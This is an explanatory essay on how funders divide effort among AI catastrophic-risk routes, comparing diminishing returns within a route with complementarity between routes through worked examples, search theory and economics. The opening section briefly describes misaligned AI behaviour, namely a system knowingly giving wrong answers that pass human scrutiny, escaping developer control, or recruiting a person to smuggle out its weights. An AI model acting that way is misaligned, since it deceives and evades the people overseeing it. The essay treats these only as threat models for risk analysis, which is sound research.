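# Diminishing returns within an AI risk route and complementarity between routes: how to tell them apart

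## Two reasons to spread effort across AI risk routes

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe several dangers. For instance, people might use a powerful system as a weapon, or a system might act against its developers' wishes and escape their control. A foundation, government or AI company with a budget for reducing the total risk has to divide that budget among such dangers.

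Suppose a funder compares two AI risk routes. Work on misuse by malicious people already has plenty of money and skilled staff, while work on systems that defy their developers has little of either, so the funder moves the whole budget to the neglected route.

Either of two beliefs could justify that decision. The funder may think that people working on misuse have already done the easy and effective things, so another grant would remove little of the remaining risk. Economists call this diminishing returns. Or the funder may think that another grant on misuse would work as well as the last one, but that preventing misuse is worth little while an uncontrolled system is likely to wreck the world anyway. On that view, progress on the neglected danger makes progress on misuse more valuable, which economists call complementarity. Both beliefs can lead to the same budget, but they imply different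 values for another grant on misuse.

### What counts as a route

A route is one way advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophe as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global political order.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, gives a widely used division of AI risk into four areas. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses it to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for example by giving confident answers that pass human scrutiny but that it knows are wrong. In a mistake, the system causes harm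 without knowing that it would. For example, an AI agent running a power grid may overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions between many people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented.

Shah and colleagues divide AI risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defending against a hostile person takes different measures from defending against a hostile machine. The resulting areas are convenient units for a budget, since a grant usually pays for a particular kind of remedy. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment because they expect mistakes to cause severe harm far less often and consider structural risks much harder for an AI developer to address. A lopsided budget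 can therefore reflect what an organisation is able to influence, rather than either of the funder's beliefs.

Chin divides AI risk differently, into six categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. Chin considers the categories in this literature "fairly subjective".

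The boundaries between routes are also not firm. A misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Shah and colleagues count that case as a combination of misuse and misalignment. The failure-mode analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes separate pathways for autonomous misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure, but calls them "neither mutually exclusive nor assumed independent". For example, competition may weaken safeguards, and a badly run organisation may give systems more access than it should.

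Remedies also overlap. Google DeepMind's plans against both misuse and misalignment include monitoring and limits on access, so money spent on monitoring may lower both risks. Assigning each unit of effort to a single route is therefore a simplification, but it helps clarify the basic quantities.

### How the risk on one route falls with effort

Effort means the money, people or time spent on reducing the risk from one route. Authors choose a unit to suit their question. The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, measures spending as a share of national income, while Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures the computing power an AI laboratory devotes to safety research.

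A route's risk curve gives the probability of catastrophe by that route as a function of the effort spent on it. The route's residual risk is the probability that remains at the current level of effort. A route is strong if its residual risk is low compared with that of the other routes.

Suppose that a route starts at a risk of 16% and that each unit of effort halves whatever is left. In symbols, with e for effort,

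r(e) = 16% × (1/2)^e.

The risk then falls from 16% to 8%, 4% and 2%. The first unit of effort removes eight percentage points, the second four and the third two. Each unit removes less risk than the one before it, which is what diminishing returns means.

This halving curve is a special case of the formula that Jones uses for extinction risk from AI:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), x is effort, measured as spending per person, and N is the number of people. The starting risk is δ₀, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α sets how fast spending works. If φ equals 1, all of the risk is removable, and each additional fixed amount of spending halves it. Jones's baseline sets φ at one half. With successive increases of that same amount, a route that starts at 16% would then fall to 12%, 10% and 9%, and no budget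 would bring it below 8%.

Because of the floor, a route can have high residual risk and still gain little from more work, so funding the worst route may not reduce risk the most. A route at 9% on the curve with the floor has more residual risk than a route at 4% on the halving curve, but the next unit of effort would lower the first route's risk by only half a percentage point and the second's by two.

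Diminishing returns within a route are an assumption, and the curve could have other shapes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the usual argument for diminishing returns in alignment research, which is that people solve the easiest problems first, so the risk might fall quickly and then slowly. Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model of information security similarly assumes that extra protection achieves less and less, and according to the summary of their work in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the last vulnerabilities are the most expensive to remove. But the same 2022 paper also makes a rough estimate with a straight line, in which the risk starts at 50% and alignment research reduces it by about one percentage point a year for 50 years, so the last year of work removes as much risk as the first.

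Gan derives the curve from a mechanism instead. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that scales down every later danger, so earlier work gives longer protection. In Gan's main scenario, shifting computing power from paying customers to safety work, much of it early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These figures depend on assumed risks and are not forecasts. The model covers only misalignment, so it does not have to account for how several routes combine.

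### How the risks of separate routes join

With two routes, calculating the overall risk requires both their curves and a combination rule, which is a formula that turns the risks of the separate routes into one overall risk. We want to know the survival probability, S, which is the probability that no route leads to catastrophe.

If the residual risk is 16% for misalignment (r1) and 10% for misuse (r2), then out of 1,000 possible futures, misalignment would cause catastrophe in 160 and misuse in 100. The number of futures that avoid catastrophe depends on how much these two groups overlap.

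If they do not overlap at all, the risks simply sum, and

S = 1 − (r1 + r2).

Under the additive rule, which adds the risks from the two routes, catastrophe occurs in 260 futures and is avoided in 740. The rule holds if and only if no future contains catastrophe through both routes, and the gain from work on one route then does not depend on the state of the other. When some futures do contain both, addition counts them twice, as the course chapter *Probability Tools and Techniques* (2009) explains, but the error is small if both risks are small.

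Under the independent rule, catastrophe by one route is neither more nor less likely in the futures where the other route also leads to one. The chances of escaping each route then multiply:

S = (1 − r1)(1 − r2).

Misuse would strike in a tenth of the 160 misalignment futures, so the two groups share 16 futures. In total, 244 futures end in catastrophe and 756 do not. Engineers use this formula for a series system, a machine that stops if any one of its parts fails. *Degradation Analysis of Probabilistic Parallel Choice Systems* (2014) points out that such a system is less reliable than its least reliable part. The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is often untrue in practice. Lundteigen and Rausand warn in *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)* that the combinations of faults that can bring a system down are not normally independent, because several of them may include the same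 basic fault. A single security lapse at an AI company, for example, could contribute to both misuse and misalignment.

Overlap can also be complete. If every future with a misuse catastrophe is also one with a misalignment catastrophe, the 100 lie entirely inside the 160, and 840 futures escape. Only the higher residual risk counts:

S = 1 − max(r1, r2).

This is the weakest-link rule, the extreme form of complementarity. Lowering misuse risk from 10% to 5% changes nothing here, because misalignment would still cause catastrophe in the same 160 futures.

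If the individual risks are fixed, the chance of survival can't fall below the additive figure or rise above the weakest-link figure, however the risks overlap. These limits are called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) discusses them for chains of AI agents in which every agent has to do its part, and describes them as sharp, meaning that some pattern of overlap reaches each bound. Independent risks give a figure between the two. Nobody has settled which pattern applies to AI catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki leave the joining function, Φ, as a placeholder because specifying it would require comparable scores for the pathways and an explicit treatment of their overlap.

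The result of the weakest-link rule can also depend on how the risk is divided into routes. Chin separates sudden from gradual loss of control. Suppose someone splits the 16% for misalignment this way, into two non-overlapping routes of 8% each. The total under the additive rule stays at 26%. But a careless use of the weakest-link rule would now treat misuse, at 10%, as the worst route and give a survival probability of 90% instead of 84%, even though the actual risk hasn't changed.

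### Changing the curve without changing the rule

A risk curve describes a single route, while a combination rule describes how routes join. Neither determines the other, so a halving curve or a straight line can go with any of the three rules.

In the table, misuse risk stays at 10%, and two units of effort go to misalignment, which starts at 16%. They reduce misalignment risk to 4% on the halving curve and to 12% on a straight line that falls two percentage points per unit.

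| Misalignment risk | S, additive | S, independent | S, weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (no effort yet) | 74% | 75.6% | 84% |
| 4% (halving curve, two units) | 86% | 86.4% | 90% |
| 12% (straight line, two units) | 78% | 79.2% | 88% |

On the halving curve, the two units remove 12 percentage points of misalignment risk under all three rules. Survival rises by the full 12 points under the additive rule, 10.8 under the independent rule and 6 under the weakest-link rule. The weakest-link gain stops at 6 points because misuse becomes the worst route once misalignment risk drops below 10%.

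The marginal return to effort on a route is the gain in survival probability from the next unit spent there. The curve determines how much risk that unit removes from the route, and the rule determines how much removing that risk raises the probability of survival. The funder who thinks that the good misuse projects have run out is making a claim about the misuse curve. If a funder instead thinks that safety from misuse is worth little while misalignment remains likely, that is a claim about the rule, and it could be true even if the misuse curve were a straight line.

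## Why opposite structures can recommend the same allocation

Suppose two funders disagree only about the combination rule. Both have four units of effort to spend, and both believe that misalignment risk starts at 16%, misuse risk starts at 4%, and each unit halves the risk on the route that receives it. The additive funder thinks the two risks sum, so diminishing returns are the only reason to split the effort. The weakest-link funder thinks only the higher residual risk counts. Both should still spend three units on misalignment and one on misuse.

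### Dividing a fixed budget between additive routes

The additive funder wants the lowest possible sum of residual risks. If the last unit spent on misuse removed one percentage point of risk but would remove four if spent on misalignment, moving it lowers the total by three points. The funder can keep moving units until no move helps. At that point the last unit removes the same amount of risk on every funded route, and a route receives nothing if even its first unit would remove less than that.

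This is the equal-marginal-return rule. In symbols, with r′ for the slope of a risk curve,

r1′(e1) = r2′(e2) = −λ,

where λ is the risk that the last small amount of effort removes, per unit. The rule is exact when the funder can divide effort finely, and it depends on diminishing returns. If both curves were straight lines, their slopes would never become equal, and the whole budget would go to the steeper one until no risk remained on that route.

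In the example, successive units remove 8, 4, 2 and 1 percentage points from misalignment, but only 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 from misuse. The four largest removals are 8, 4, 2 and 2, so three units go to misalignment and one to misuse.

| Units on misalignment | Units on misuse | Misalignment risk | Misuse risk | Sum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| 3 | 1 | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
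| 2 | 2 | 4% | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| 1 | 3 | 8% | 0.5% | 8.5% | 8% |
| 0 | 4 | 16% | 0.25% | 16.25% | 16% |

The same mathematics appeared in naval search theory in the 1940s. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, sets out the model of Bernard Koopman, who studied how to look for a submarine or a downed pilot. The target lies in one of two regions, with probabilities p1 and p2, and the searcher can travel a fixed total distance. If W is the width of the strip that the searcher covers, then searching a distance L1 in a region of area A1 and L2 in a region of area A2 leaves a chance of missing the target of

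p1 e^(−WL1/A1) + p2 e^(−WL2/A2).

The target cannot be in both regions, so the two terms add, and each falls exponentially like a halving curve. Koopman found a threshold for each region, beyond which it looks so unpromising compared with the other that the searcher should ignore it and use the whole distance in the other.

### Why the weakest-link funder agrees

The last column of the table gives the weakest-link funder's view. A split of three units and one unit lowers the higher risk to 2%, while every other whole-unit split leaves it at 4% or more.

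The agreement does not depend on the budget being four. Suppose a split leaves misalignment riskier than misuse while misuse still has some money, and a small amount of that money is moved to misalignment. Both risks halve at the same rate, so the misalignment risk falls by the same fraction as the misuse risk rises. Because the misalignment risk is larger, it falls by more than the misuse risk rises, and the sum falls. The higher risk also falls, because it is the misalignment risk. The original split was therefore not the best under either rule. The same argument, with the names exchanged, rules out any split that leaves misuse riskier.

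A split passes this test only if the residual risks are equal, or if all the money goes to misalignment and misalignment is still at least as risky as misuse. Exactly one split qualifies for any budget. Up to a budget of two units, everything goes to misalignment, because its risk must halve twice to fall from 16% to the 4% risk of misuse. With a larger budget B, misalignment receives B/2 + 1 units and misuse receives B/2 − 1. Both funders split their budgets this way.

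Watching the budget grow doesn't help an observer tell the two structures apart either. Koopman noticed that a searcher who plans one stage well, fails to find the target and then plans the next stage well puts the same total effort into each region as one who planned the whole search from the start. Engler reports that James Dobbie later worked out conditions under which this holds. Likewise, an additive funder who spends a little at a time, always where it removes the most risk, works on misalignment until the risks are level and then keeps them level. A funder who always works on the worst route does the same.

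The independent rule gives the same answer. With three units on misalignment and one on misuse, the survival probability is 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.04%. Putting all four units on misalignment, or two on each, gives 95.04%.

There is a general theorem behind this. It helps to count how many halvings separate each risk from certainty: about 2.64 for a risk of 16% and 4.64 for one of 4%. Each unit of effort adds one to the count for its route. The total risk is then a sum in which the same convex function, 2 to the power of minus the count, applies to both routes. Schoot Uiterkamp, Gerards and Hurink (2020), in *On a reduction for a class of resource allocation problems*, study costs of the form

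a_i f(x_i/a_i + b_i),

where x_i is the amount that activity i receives, a_i and b_i are fixed numbers and f is a convex function that all the activities share. They prove that one allocation is optimal for every choice of f. Equal halving rates are the case in which every a_i is 1 and b_i is the starting count. A funder who minimised the sum of the squared risks, or of their tenth powers, would therefore also choose three and one.

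### Where the two funders part

Now suppose that halving the misuse risk takes two units instead, and that the budget is six units. A small amount of effort then removes half as large a fraction of the misuse risk as of the misalignment risk. For the additive funder, marginal returns are therefore equal when the remaining misuse risk is twice the remaining misalignment risk. The best split is four units on misalignment and two on misuse, which leaves a 1% misalignment risk and a 2% misuse risk.

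The weakest-link funder still wants the two risks to be equal. That requires about 3.33 units on misalignment and 2.67 on misuse, and leaves each risk at about 1.59%. The risks then sum to about 3.17%, compared with 3% under the additive funder's split, but the largest single risk is about 1.59% instead of 2%.

Koopman's regions differ in the same way if one is larger. Doubling a region's area doubles the distance the searcher has to cover to reduce the chance of a miss by a given fraction. The best search of both regions equalises the remaining probability per square mile, so it leaves twice as much probability in a region twice the size.

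The agreement between the funders is a special case. In *A characterization of simultaneous optimization, majorization, and (bi)submodular polyhedra*, Schoot Uiterkamp (2022) studies when one allocation is best for a whole class of objectives, roughly those that never get worse when amounts with a fixed total become more even. The class includes both the sum and the maximum of the risks, if amounts are counted in halvings. For most problems no such allocation exists. Among the convex sets of options that Schoot Uiterkamp considers, only base polyhedra, on which the total amount is always the same, guarantee one from every starting point. With equal halving rates, a fixed budget buys a fixed total number of halvings, which meets the condition. If the rates differ, the total depends on where the money goes, and the guarantee fails.

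A floor under one risk can make the funders' allocations differ much more. Suppose that misalignment follows Jones's curve, with its floor at 8%, while misuse has no floor. Each unit still halves the removable risk on its route. With four units, the additive funder equalises the removable parts by spending 2.5 units on misalignment and 1.5 on misuse, which leaves misalignment at about 9.4% and misuse at about 1.4%. The weakest-link funder spends all four on misalignment, which lowers it to 8.5% and leaves misuse at 4%.

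What an observer can learn from a split therefore depends on what they know about the curves. Suppose they see a funder spend four units on misalignment and two on misuse. If each unit halves the risk on its route, this is the best split of six units under either rule, and it leaves a 1% risk on each route. If misuse needs two units per halving, the same split is best only under the additive rule. The observer would have some evidence against the weakest-link rule if the funder knowingly left unequal risks on two funded routes. However, a list of grants doesn't include the remaining risks, so the observer has to calculate them from the curves the funder had in mind. Unequal risks alone wouldn't establish the additive rule, because it predicts a particular ratio between them that also depends on the curves. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, extended Koopman's theory because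 the exponential curve was a fair assumption for many military searches but had drawbacks elsewhere. Engler gives oil exploration and mine prospecting as examples where the exponential curve fails.

### How a fixed budget links separate routes

Even when two routes are additive, a fixed budget links what a funder spends on each, because every unit spent on one is a unit not spent on the other.

Suppose new evidence raises the starting risk of misalignment from 16% to 64%, and nothing changes about misuse. The first four units spent on misalignment would now remove 32, 16, 8 and 4 percentage points, while the first unit spent on misuse would still remove two. With a budget of four units, the additive funder moves the last unit from misuse to misalignment, where it removes four points instead of two, and spends nothing on misuse. Misuse work is as valuable as before, but an observer could easily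 conclude that it has become less valuable while misalignment is so dangerous, which is what the weakest-link funder believes.

With an open-ended budget, the additive funder's spending on each route depends only on that route's own curve and on the cut-off, so spending on one route is no longer linked to spending on the other. If the funder pays for any unit that removes at least two percentage points of risk, misalignment spending rises from three units to five after the bad news, and misuse spending stays at one unit.

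The cut-off has the same role as λ in the equal-marginal-return rule. A fixed budget makes λ depend on every route. *Rate-Distortion Bounds for Heterogeneous Random Fields on Finite Lattices* (2026) shows the same dependence in data compression, for data that fall into several regions with separate compression costs. A single limit on the total error gives all the regions a common multiplier, and the best plan equalises the saving per unit of error across them.

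A fixed budget also hides a disagreement about how much to spend in total. In this example, the starting risks are again 16% and 4%, and the weakest-link funder has the same open-ended budget and the same cut-off of two points per unit. The first two units go to misalignment and lower the higher risk by eight points and then by four. Both risks are then 4%, so lowering the higher risk by another two points takes two more units, one on each route. That is only one point per unit, so the weakest-link funder stops after two units while the additive funder pays for four, even though both would allocate a fixed budget of four units in the same way.

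### Constant returns on routes that multiply

So far the curves have had diminishing returns under every rule. The opposite arrangement, with constant returns on each route and complementarity between routes, can produce the same kind of budget. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, analyse this case before testing how people handle it. Their decision-maker faces several independent risks and wants to maximise the probability of surviving all of them,

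S = (s1 + a1v1) × (s2 + a2v2) × … × (sn + anvn).

Here s_i is the probability of surviving risk i with no extra spending, v_i is the amount spent on the risk, and a_i is its addressability, the increase in survival probability per unit spent. This increase is constant, and the model assumes the budget is too small to eliminate any single risk.

The best allocation follows from comparing small changes. One more unit on risk i raises its own factor by a_i, which multiplies S by 1 + a_i/(s_i + a_iv_i). The next small amount should therefore go to the risk with the lowest value of

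c_i(v_i) = (s_i + a_iv_i)/a_i = s_i/a_i + v_i.

Elga and colleagues call this ratio the complacency of a risk. It is low if survival is unlikely or if spending reduces the risk effectively. Each unit spent on a risk raises its complacency by exactly one, however addressable the risk is. The decision-maker therefore spends on the risk with the lowest complacency until it matches the next lowest, then spends on both so that they rise together, and so on until the money runs out.

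The final amounts follow directly. If k risks receive money from a budget T, they all end at the same level. The sum of their final complacencies is the sum of their starting complacencies plus T, so that level is the average starting complacency of the k risks plus T/k. Each funded risk therefore receives

v_i = T/k + (average starting complacency − c_i),

where c_i is its own starting complacency, s_i/a_i. To find k, one ranks the risks from the lowest starting complacency upwards and takes the largest k for which the formula still gives the last risk a positive amount.

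For example, suppose the chance of surviving misalignment is 20%, the chance of surviving misuse is 40%, and each unit adds ten percentage points to whichever chance it is spent on. The complacencies are 2 and 4. With a budget of four, the formula gives three units to misalignment and one to misuse, the same split as before. Both survival chances end at 50%, so the overall chance of survival is 25%. Splitting the units evenly, or spending all four on misalignment, would give 24%.

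This time returns within each route are constant, so the fourth unit on a route adds as many percentage points to that route's survival chance as the first. The funder spreads the money because progress on one route makes work on the other more valuable. Before any misalignment work, the chance of surviving misalignment is 20%, so a unit that adds ten points to the chance of surviving misuse raises overall survival by only two points. After three units on misalignment, that 20% has risen to 50%, and the same unit on misuse raises overall survival by five points.

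Elga and colleagues illustrate how strongly maximising a product favours improving the weaker factor. With survival chances of 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, because 9% × 40% is 3.6% and 4% × 80% is 3.2%. If each improvement would cost the whole budget and the money were divisible, spending 60% of it on the first risk and 40% on the second would be better still, giving an overall survival chance of about 3.9%. If the aim were instead to maximise the sum of the survival chances, all the money would go to the second risk, which has the higher addressability.

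### Turning the product into a sum

Taking logarithms converts this case into a sum with diminishing returns. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

log S = log(s1 + a1v1) + log(s2 + a2v2) + … + log(sn + anvn).

The same allocation maximizes S and log S, because log S rises whenever S does. But log S is a sum in which each term depends on only one route and flattens as spending on that route rises. In the example with complacencies of 2 and 4, the terms are log(2 + v1) and log(4 + v2), apart from a constant. Extra spending on misalignment raises log S at the rate 1/(2 + v1). This return doesn't depend on spending on the other route, and it diminishes even though the chance of surviving misalignment rises linearly with spending.

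One could object that nobody cares about the logarithm of the survival probability. The objection is right about the value of the work, and the logarithm is only one of many rescalings that leave the ranking of allocations unchanged. But an additive funder could hold ordinary beliefs about risk that have the same form. Suppose this funder thinks that misalignment risk starts at 30%, misuse risk starts at 20%, and the risks fall by

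10 × ln((2 + v1)/2) and 10 × ln((4 + v2)/4)

percentage points. At three units and one unit, the marginal return is two points per unit on both routes, so that is again the best split. In fact, this funder ranks all possible splits, with any budget of up to four units, exactly as the funder with the product does. They differ only about how much a unit is worth. The additive funder expects the first unit on misuse to raise survival by about 2.2 points, however much misalignment work there has been. For the funder with the product, the figure is two points before that work and five after it.

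Elga and colleagues assume constant returns to keep the solution simple, and they call the assumption "unrealistic in most real-world scenarios". They add that a modified version of the mathematics would accommodate diminishing returns. Diminishing returns and complementarity are compatible, and a funder with halving curves and the independent rule has both reasons to spread the money.

Communication engineers call the logarithmic problem water-filling. *Communicating with Convexity*, an article from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, describes dividing a fixed amount of transmission power between channels to maximise the sum of log(α_i + x_i), where x_i is the power that channel i receives. Each α_i is like the height of the floor in one part of a tank, and the power is like water poured in, which fills the lowest parts first. If α_i equals s_i/a_i, this sum equals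 log S apart from a constant. The article's three channels have floors at 0.8, 1 and 1.2. With a total power of 1, they would receive about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13, and the surface would settle at about 1.33 in all three.

### From a sum to the weakest link

Work on computer networks shows a continuous path from additive objectives to weakest-link ones. In *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, Mo and Walrand (2000) ask how users should share a network's capacity. They maximise the sum of an increasing concave function of each user's transmission rate, so extra speed is worth less to users who already have a lot. If all users have equal weight and share one link, the best plan gives them equal rates whatever the concave function is, so an observer can't infer from the equal shares how quickly returns diminish.

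With two links, the choice of function affects the allocation. Suppose one user's data crosses both links and two other users each need a different link. Any capacity given to the first user reduces what is left for both of the others. If each link has a capacity of 1 and the function is the logarithm, the first user gets a third. The max-min rule, which makes the lowest rate as high as possible, gives that user a half.

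Mo and Walrand connect these two answers with a family of functions,

f(x) = x^(1−α)/(1−α),

or log x if α is 1. The number α controls how sharply returns diminish. *On the Aloha throughput-fairness tradeoff* (2016) describes the bottom end of the scale, where α is 0, as a straight line with no diminishing returns at all. As α grows without limit, the best allocation approaches the max-min one.

*Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) proves that an α-fair allocation approaches a max-min allocation as α grows. At an α-fair allocation, no possible change can raise the total of users' gains and losses when each is weighted by 1/x^α, where x is that user's current share. When α is very large, a small share has far more weight than a larger one, so a user can gain only if somebody who has less loses, which is the definition of a max-min allocation.

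We can apply the same construction to risks by raising each residual risk to a power p before adding them. If p is 1, this is the additive rule. If p is 10, a risk of 2% counts 1,024 times as much as a risk of 1%, so the higher risk almost completely determines the total. The table applies this to the earlier case with a budget of six, in which misuse needs two units per halving.

| Power p | Units on misalignment | Units on misuse | Misalignment risk | Misuse risk |
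|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (additive) | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00% | 2.00% |
| 2 | 3.67 | 2.33 | 1.26% | 1.78% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 2.53 | 1.45% | 1.66% |
| 10 | 3.40 | 2.60 | 1.52% | 1.62% |
| No limit (weakest link) | 3.33 | 2.67 | 1.59% | 1.59% |

Each row except the last is the best choice for some additive funder. Raising a halving curve to the tenth power gives another exponential curve, on which each unit produces ten times as many halvings. A funder who believed that the curves were this steep and that the risks sum would spend 3.40 and 2.60 units, while a weakest-link funder with the original curves would spend 3.33 and 2.67. Only someone who knew the budget and the curves very accurately could tell the two funders apart by their spending.

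*A Fast Distributed Stateless Algorithm for α-Fair Packing Problems* (2015) gives a general bound for network problems, under which the allocation is within a distance ε of the max-min one if α exceeds 1/ε times a logarithm that depends on the size of the problem. Halving ε therefore requires at most about doubling α. Still, *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) calls the max-min limit "fundamentally different", which is right about the value of work. With any finite p, more work on the strong route lowers the sum at least slightly, whereas in the limit it achieves nothing until the other route has caught up.

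A funder may also work on the worst route without holding either belief. In *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal*, Banerjee, Deo-Campo Vuong and Kleinberg (2026) study resources that arrive over time, each of which can go only to certain recipients. Water-filling gives each arriving resource to whichever eligible recipients have the least so far. They prove that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee for a large class of objectives that favour balance, even though water-filling doesn't use the objective. In such a setting, a funder who didn't know how the routes combine could reasonably adopt the same policy as one who was sure.

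## What complementarity means and on which scale to measure it

Funders can agree on every grant and still disagree about what a unit of effort is worth, because ranking allocations takes less information than valuing them. Because of this difference, economists ended up with two definitions of complementary goods.

### Two meanings from economics

The older meaning comes from Francis Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto. In their sense, two goods are complementary if having more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and competitive if it lowers it. For two AI risk routes with efforts e1 and e2, the corresponding quantity is the cross-derivative of the survival probability,

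S12 = ∂²S/∂e1∂e2,

which is the rate at which effort on one route changes the marginal return to effort on the other. The routes are complementary if S12 is positive and substitutes if it is negative. If the risks sum, it is zero.

For whole projects, the interaction contrast measures complementarity. It is the gain from work on route A when route B has been improved, minus the gain when route B has not. Suppose two routes are independent. One project would raise the chance of escaping a misalignment catastrophe from 50% to 75%, and another would raise the chance of escaping a misuse catastrophe from 60% to 80%. The overall chance of survival is 30% with neither project, 40% with the misuse project, 45% with the misalignment project and 60% with both. The misuse project adds 10 percentage points on its own and 15 after the misalignment project, so the contrast is +5 points.

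John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rejected this approach for consumer goods. Choices reveal only which bundle of goods a person prefers, and, as Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, point out, successively better positions might as well carry the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. They therefore described how goods relate by the trades that leave a person exactly as well off as before. The marginal rate of substitution of Y for X is the amount of Y that just makes up for losing a small unit of X. An indifference curve joins all the combinations that the person finds equally good. The elasticity of substitution is then

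(relative change in the ratio Y/X) ÷ (relative change in the marginal rate of substitution),

measured along such a curve. It is infinite for perfect substitutes, whose curve is a straight line. It is zero for goods that people must use in fixed proportions, whose curve is a right angle.

For work on AI risk, each curve joins the pairs of efforts that give the same survival probability. Under the weakest-link rule, each curve forms a right angle. At the corner, the two residual risks are equal, and no amount of extra effort on one route makes up for less effort on the other.

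Hicks and Allen held that if there are only two goods, they are always substitutes to some degree, so complementarity needs at least three. By their definition, Y is complementary with X if a person who buys more X because it has become cheaper, while staying equally well off, also buys more Y and less of something else. This is stricter than the common practice of treating a low elasticity as complementarity.

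This strict test would miss the complementarity between routes under the independent rule. Suppose a funder faces three independent routes, each with constant or diminishing returns, and wants to reach a given overall chance of survival at the lowest cost. If misuse work becomes cheaper, the funder buys more of it and less work on the other two routes. The test therefore classes every pair of routes as substitutes, even though progress on each raises the gain from progress on the others.

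Other economists were unhappy with the new definitions too. According to Weinstein's *Direct Complementarity* (2020), George Stigler wrote in 1950 that it was "difficult to see the purpose" of the Hicks–Allen definition, and Paul Samuelson, who surveyed the dispute in 1974, complained that definitions based on demand concern complementarity only indirectly. In Samuelson's example, sugar goes with both coffee and tea, but people take more of it in tea. If a higher coffee price makes them switch to tea, they will buy more sugar, and a test based on prices will class coffee and sugar as substitutes.

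Economists have proposed many measures of complementarity and never settled on one. Simmons (1984), in *A Complement to Pearce on Complements*, sorts them into cardinal measures, which need a particular utility scale, and ordinal measures, which need only a ranking. The question about another misuse grant is cardinal because it is about how much survival the grant would add.

### How trade-off curves absorb diminishing returns

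The elasticity of substitution can be very low even when work on one route has no effect on the value of work on the other. Suppose the total risk is

R = A1·e1^(−b) + A2·e2^(−b),

where A1, A2 and b are positive numbers. If b is 1, doubling the effort on a route halves its risk, and if b is 2, doubling the effort quarters it. The formula makes sense only once there is enough effort to keep the total below 100%. The risks sum, so the cross-derivative is zero.

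Now hold the total risk constant. Losing a little misalignment effort raises the risk at the rate b·A1·e1^(−b−1), and adding a little misuse effort lowers it at the rate b·A2·e2^(−b−1). The marginal rate of substitution of misuse effort for misalignment effort is the ratio of the two:

M = (A1/A2) × (e2/e1)^(1+b).

A 1% rise in e2/e1 therefore raises M by about (1 + b)%, so the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 + b) everywhere on the curve. Economists call a function with this property a constant-elasticity function.

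In the table, the two routes start with equal risks and equal effort, and the funder then cuts misuse effort by 20%.

| b | Elasticity of substitution | Extra misalignment effort that keeps the total risk unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 33% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 51% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 177% |
| 4 | 1/5 | No amount is enough |

In the last row, the cut multiplies misuse risk by about 2.4. Misuse risk alone is then greater than the two risks combined were before the cut, so even removing all the misalignment risk would not restore the old total. As b grows further, the curves approach the right angles of the weakest-link rule.

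The next unit of misalignment effort removes the same amount of risk whatever happens on misuse, even though these curves alone could suggest that the routes are strong complements. The curves bend because of diminishing returns, which make misuse effort very valuable when there is little of it. Halving curves have the same effect, although their elasticity is not constant. In the earlier example with starting risks of 16% and 4%, the elasticity at the best split falls from about 0.96 with a budget of four units to 0.30 with a budget of ten, even though the total risk is always the sum of the two risks.

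A funder can therefore infer from a low elasticity of substitution that neglecting either route would be harmful, but not whether progress on one route changes the value of progress on the other.

### Rescaling can reverse the sign

The Edgeworth–Pareto measure avoids that problem but has one of its own, which Allen set out in mathematical form in Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II*. Let f be any increasing function, such as the logarithm. The cross-derivative of f(S) is

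f′(S)·S12 + f″(S)·S1·S2,

where S1 and S2 are the marginal returns to effort on the two routes. The first term has the same sign as S12. The sign of the second depends on whether f bends upwards or downwards, and a sharp enough bend makes it the larger term. Complementary routes can turn into substitutes in this way, or the reverse, while every ranking of allocations stays the same.

The two projects from the earlier example show the effect. 1/S is the number of equally likely futures for each one that survives. Fewer is better, so the table uses −1/S.

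| Scale | Gain from the misuse project alone | Gain after the misalignment project | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10 points | 15 points | +5 points |
| log S | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0 |
| −1/S | 0.83 | 0.56 | −0.28 |

All three scales rank the four situations in the same order: having both projects is best and having neither is worst. But the projects are complements on the first scale, independent on the second and substitutes on the third.

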